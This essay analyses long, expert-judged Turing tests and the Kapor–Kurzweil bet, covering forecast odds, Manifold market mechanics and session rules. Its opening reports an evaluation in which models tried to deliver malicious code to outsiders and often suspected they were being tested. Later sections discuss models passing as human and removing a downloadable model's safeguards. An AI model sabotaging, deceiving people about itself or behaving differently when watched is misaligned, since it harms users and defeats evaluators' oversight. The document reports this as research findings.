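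The method works only if the candidate behaves the same way in the exercise as outside it. In a wider evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, its successor Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Claude Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers could not tell how much of this improvement was real, because Anthropic's newer models suspected a test of their behaviour much more often than Mythos 5, which considered the possibility in only 2% of runs.

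GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was receiving were fabricated, so it might have behaved differently on the real internet. In a Turing test, the judge is obviously making up the caterer and the deposit, so a candidate's care with that deposit is weak evidence that it would be careful with a real one.

The judge also has to decide what happens next, so a plan succeeds if she thinks it would. This is adequate for a missed flight, which has predictable consequences, but not when the outcome depends on something she has overlooked. When GPT-6 Astra set a token limit too low in its work for Epoch, real runs came back empty. A judge inventing the results of that experiment would have known to make the runs empty only if she had spotted the bad setting herself. She also can't type fast enough to imitate a large project.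 At 60 words a minute, she could produce 7,200 words in two hours, while some programs write that much to a log file in seconds.

Beyond that point, the machine has to act on something real, and more realistic tests are more dangerous. AISI's normal procedure in July was to leave the internet connected, though Anthropic says AISI no longer does this. Organisers of a test like Ng's would have to choose between real customers, whom the machine might mislead, and actors, whom it might recognise. They could reduce the risk by capping purchases at $50 and having someone approve every message before it is sent, but that person would also catch some of the mistakes the organisers wanted to count.

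## What the forecasts and betting odds measure

Apparently nobody has run a long Turing test with expert judges, but hundreds of people have forecast the result of one. Some of the questions they answer are about what a machine could do, and others are about what somebody will organise and announce.

### The odds so far

In October 2025, 525 forecasters on Metaculus gave a machine an 85% chance of passing under the rules of the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, in answer to Barnett's *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020). The odds were much lower in the main market on the bet at Manifold, which uses play money. The market's price, as shown in lists of related questions, was 64% in February 2025 (Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*), 52% that November (Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version*) and 54%, with 985 traders, by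 June 2026 (Accrue's *Manifold Creator*). The price fell during 2025, the year GPT-4.5 won 73% of its five-minute games.

A trader who believed the Metaculus figure could have bought at 54% in June 2026 and expected an average profit of 57% by the end of 2029, or about 14% a year. Some people won't tie up even play money for that long, but this probably doesn't explain the whole gap between the market and Metaculus. Traders and forecasters may also disagree about whether anyone will hold a valid test.

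In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when an AI would pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test was 10 May 2029. Two months earlier, it had been 10 March 2029, so the forecast wait was still about three years and seven months.

In October the forecasters also gave a 25% chance that someone would publish a pass before 9 November 2026. That date is now behind us, and nobody has reported one. If the forecasters ruled out the dates that have gone by and changed nothing else, their median would move to about 2031. A forecast of when someone will publish a pass can therefore get later even as models improve, because nobody runs the test.

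### An expected year that moved from 2031 to 2046

Manifold's market on a "high quality" Turing test, *AGI When?*, showed an expected year of 2031 in April 2025. In March 2026, two versions of the page archived on the same day showed 2036 and 2038, and a version archived in May showed 2046. The May version lacks comments that traders had posted by March, so its figure may be older than the archive date. Even without it, the expected year rose by at least five years, even though language models improved a great deal over the same period.

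One *AGI When?* trader noticed that Manifold's page showed 2031 although the prices gave a 62% chance of a pass by the end of 2029. Much of the difference comes from how Manifold calculates the figure. Another trader explained that it is a weighted mean, not a median. Manifold multiplies each year by its probability and adds up the results. The last option, 2049, also covers every later year and the possibility that no machine ever passes.

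Suppose traders expect a machine to pass in 2030 on average, unless it takes until 2049 or never passes. Each percentage point of probability moved from the first outcome to the second adds 0.19 years to the mean. The table shows how much probability the second outcome would need to produce each figure.

| Archived version | Expected year | Probability of "2049 or later" |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2031 | 5% |
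| May 2025 | 2034 | 21% |
| March 2026, first version | 2036 | 32% |
| March 2026, second version | 2038 | 42% |
| May 2026 | 2046 | 84% |

If the dates in the first group were all close to 2030, the median would stay close to 2030 in every row except the last. The real prices are more spread out, but the example shows that the expected year can rise by seven years just because more traders doubt that the market will ever record a pass, even if no one changes their mind about when a capable machine will arrive.

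The 2046 figure is also hard to believe when compared with the odds on the bet. A mean of 2046 is three years short of 2049, and every year up to 2029 is at least 20 years short, so those early years can have a combined probability of at most 3/20, or 15%. But traders in the market on the bet put the chance of a pass by the end of 2029 at 54%, and a machine that won the bet would presumably count as capable of passing a high-quality test. If both prices applied at the same time, at least one was badly wrong. A mean of 2038 would allow a probability of up to 55%, just enough to fit the traders' 54%.

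The market is also thinly traded. *AGI When?* shows that the expected year rose from 2031 to 2034 between April and May 2025, while the total amount traded rose only from about 970,000 to 980,000 units of play money. In an earlier *AGI When?* discussion, a trader complained that one person could swing the figure if nobody was ready to trade against them. A bet on 2043 then cost three times as much as one on 2042 or 2044, for no obvious reason.

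Traders also disagree about what they are betting on. In early 2026, one trader sold their shares because the market seemed to require somebody to bother running a test and a leading developer to build a "deeply misaligned" model that would pretend to be human. The trader thought these requirements could delay the result by years and had nothing to do with AGI. Another trader was 90% sure that the answer would fall between August and December 2026.

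The market is about when a system capable of passing the test will exist, as is the definition in *Update to Samotsvety AGI timelines*. Read literally, the market's wording doesn't require anyone to hold the test. But someone has to decide when such a system exists, and without a test they would have to rely on other evidence. None of the traders' comments directly explains the 2046 figure. The weight of the last option, the thin trading and doubts about the test all seem more likely causes than a loss of confidence in the models.

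### Several events in one price

Kurzweil wins only if a sufficiently humanlike machine exists, someone enters it, the committee holds a valid test, and the machine passes. Under the terms in Kapor and Kurzweil's *Bet 1* (2002), Kapor also wins if nobody has held a test by the end of 2029, however good the machines are.

Two traders could agree on a price of 54% while disagreeing strongly about the future of AI. One might think there is a 90% chance that a good enough machine will exist, but only a 65% chance that someone will enter it in a valid test. The other might put the chance of such a machine at 60% and be 98% sure of the test. Both might give the machine, once entered, a 92% chance of passing, which is the chance that a perfect imitator passes at least one of three trials. Multiplying each trader's three probabilities gives 54%.

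The 92% is also a high estimate. If the committee required the machine to pass two of the three trials, a perfect imitator would have a 59% chance in a single session. That is well below the 85% on Metaculus, even if it were certain that such a machine would exist and that the test would be held. Forecasters who give 85% may expect a lenient committee, several sessions, or a machine that seems more human than the foils, as GPT-4.5 did. They may also expect Kapor to concede.

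### Who would call a session, and who would pay

The bet allows sessions before 2029, but under Kurzweil's rules, he or any other committee member who calls one must provide or raise the money for it. A session at $300 an hour would cost about $37,800, nearly twice the stakes, and neither bettor could recover any of that by winning, because the stakes go to charity.

A failed early session would not settle the bet, since a later machine could still pass. Kapor therefore has no reason to call one, but Kurzweil has a good deal to gain. If a machine had a 59% chance of passing each session and the results were independent, two early sessions and the final one would give him a 93% chance of at least one pass. The Long Now Foundation can refuse to hold more than two early sessions, so he would be wise to save them for a strong machine.

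The funding rule doesn't apply to the final session in 2029, and the rules don't specify who else has to pay for it. They also don't specify who calls the session, and whoever calls a session chooses the computer. Read literally, the rules would let Kapor call the session and enter ELIZA. The committee would surely stop this, since its main task is to prevent cheating, but it may have to agree on a machine as well as on judges.

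In April 2026 the Kapor and Kurzweil page listed no session or result, and nobody seems to have called a session since. Traders on Manifold knew of no planned test, though one trader thought the Foundation was committed to holding a test in 2029. University researchers are unlikely to hold one themselves if, as CHIA reports, they largely gave up the test years ago.

A forecast can also remain in place after the contest it depends on has stopped running. In Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal*, five forecasters gave a median date of July 2031, but the contest was last held in 2019. Metaculus eventually resolved the question as "Ambiguous".

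### Machines that admit what they are

Even with a date and a budget, the organisers would need a machine that would lie about itself. Developers train their models to be honest and polite, and several traders think this will keep the best ones from passing. In the older *AGI When?* discussion, one trader argued that a judge could easily detect an AGI that never swore and always told the truth, however intelligent it was. Another replied that an AGI can pass by definition. Both could be right, since a machine may be able to imitate a person and still refuse to.

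The experiments so far suggest that this problem is smaller than the traders fear. GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and ChatGPT 5.2 all posed as humans when given only a persona prompt, and none had to be "deeply misaligned" to do so. The judges had agreed to play a guessing game, so a developer could reasonably treat the persona as acting.

Passing as human would be harder in a two-hour test with an expert. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo's responses to unsafe requests revealed that it was a machine, and an expert would have time to try many such requests. The organisers could instead use a model that anyone can download and retrain, such as Llama, with its safeguards removed. But if the best downloadable model were weaker than the best commercial one, its failure would not show that the commercial one would fail too.

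A developer could solve the problem by preparing a special version of its best model. A win would bring the developer some publicity, but possibly not the kind it wants, because the coverage would focus on its product having deceived three people for hours.

### What the two bettors say now

Kurzweil still expects to win. In a 2025 interview, reproduced in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 851 Transcript* (2025), he said that some people think current models can already pass. He had expected people to disagree about this for about five years, and thought that period had begun. By 2029, he said, everyone will accept that machines have passed. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?*, he made a similar prediction after the Eugene Goostman affair in 2014, when he expected a long run of dubious claims.

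General agreement would not win Kurzweil the bet, because the rules require a vote by three judges. He told TWiT that the Turing test is "not very well defined" and that AGI matters more. He defines AGI as the ability to do what an expert in any field can do, and expects it by the same year. He said such a machine would have to "dumb itself down" to pass the test and would also need a consistent personality, which current models didn't quite have.

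If the judges caught such a machine only because it was too clever, Kurzweil might feel that he had been right about its capability even though he lost the bet. One trader remembered someone suggesting that Kapor would break the spirit of the bet by claiming victory on those grounds. The trader disagreed, and Kapor's original argument supports the trader's view, because Kapor described the essence of the test as whether a computer can successfully impersonate a human.

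Kapor doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the bet since 2024. In 2002 he wrote that he looked forward to comparing notes with Kurzweil in 2029. Some traders think one of the two may concede before any test, perhaps Kapor, if he decides that machines could pass the test but won't lie. The rules don't mention concessions, so the Foundation would have to decide whether to accept one.

### Forecasts that don't depend on impersonation

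Other forecasts give some idea of how closely people connect the test with general capability. On the Barnett page that gives 85% for the bet, 65 forecasters gave a 13% chance that, before 2030, an AI will turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Most people couldn't do this either, and somebody would have to trust the machine with the money. Still, forecasters evidently don't assume that a machine that can pass for human in conversation could also build a very successful business.

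Forecasters seem to expect general ability to follow soon after a machine passes an easier test. On Metaculus, 41 forecasters gave a median of 1.33 years between a machine passing a "silver" Turing test and the development of an AGI system.

Manifold traders think AI could have large effects without passing the Turing test. In June 2026, according to Accrue, they gave a 77% chance that AI will be life-changing for ordinary people by the end of 2029, and a 54% chance that it will pass under the rules of Kurzweil's bet. Only 112 people had traded in the first market, and "life-changing" is vague. But if both prices are right, there is at least a 23% chance that AI will change ordinary people's lives by then and Kurzweil will still lose.
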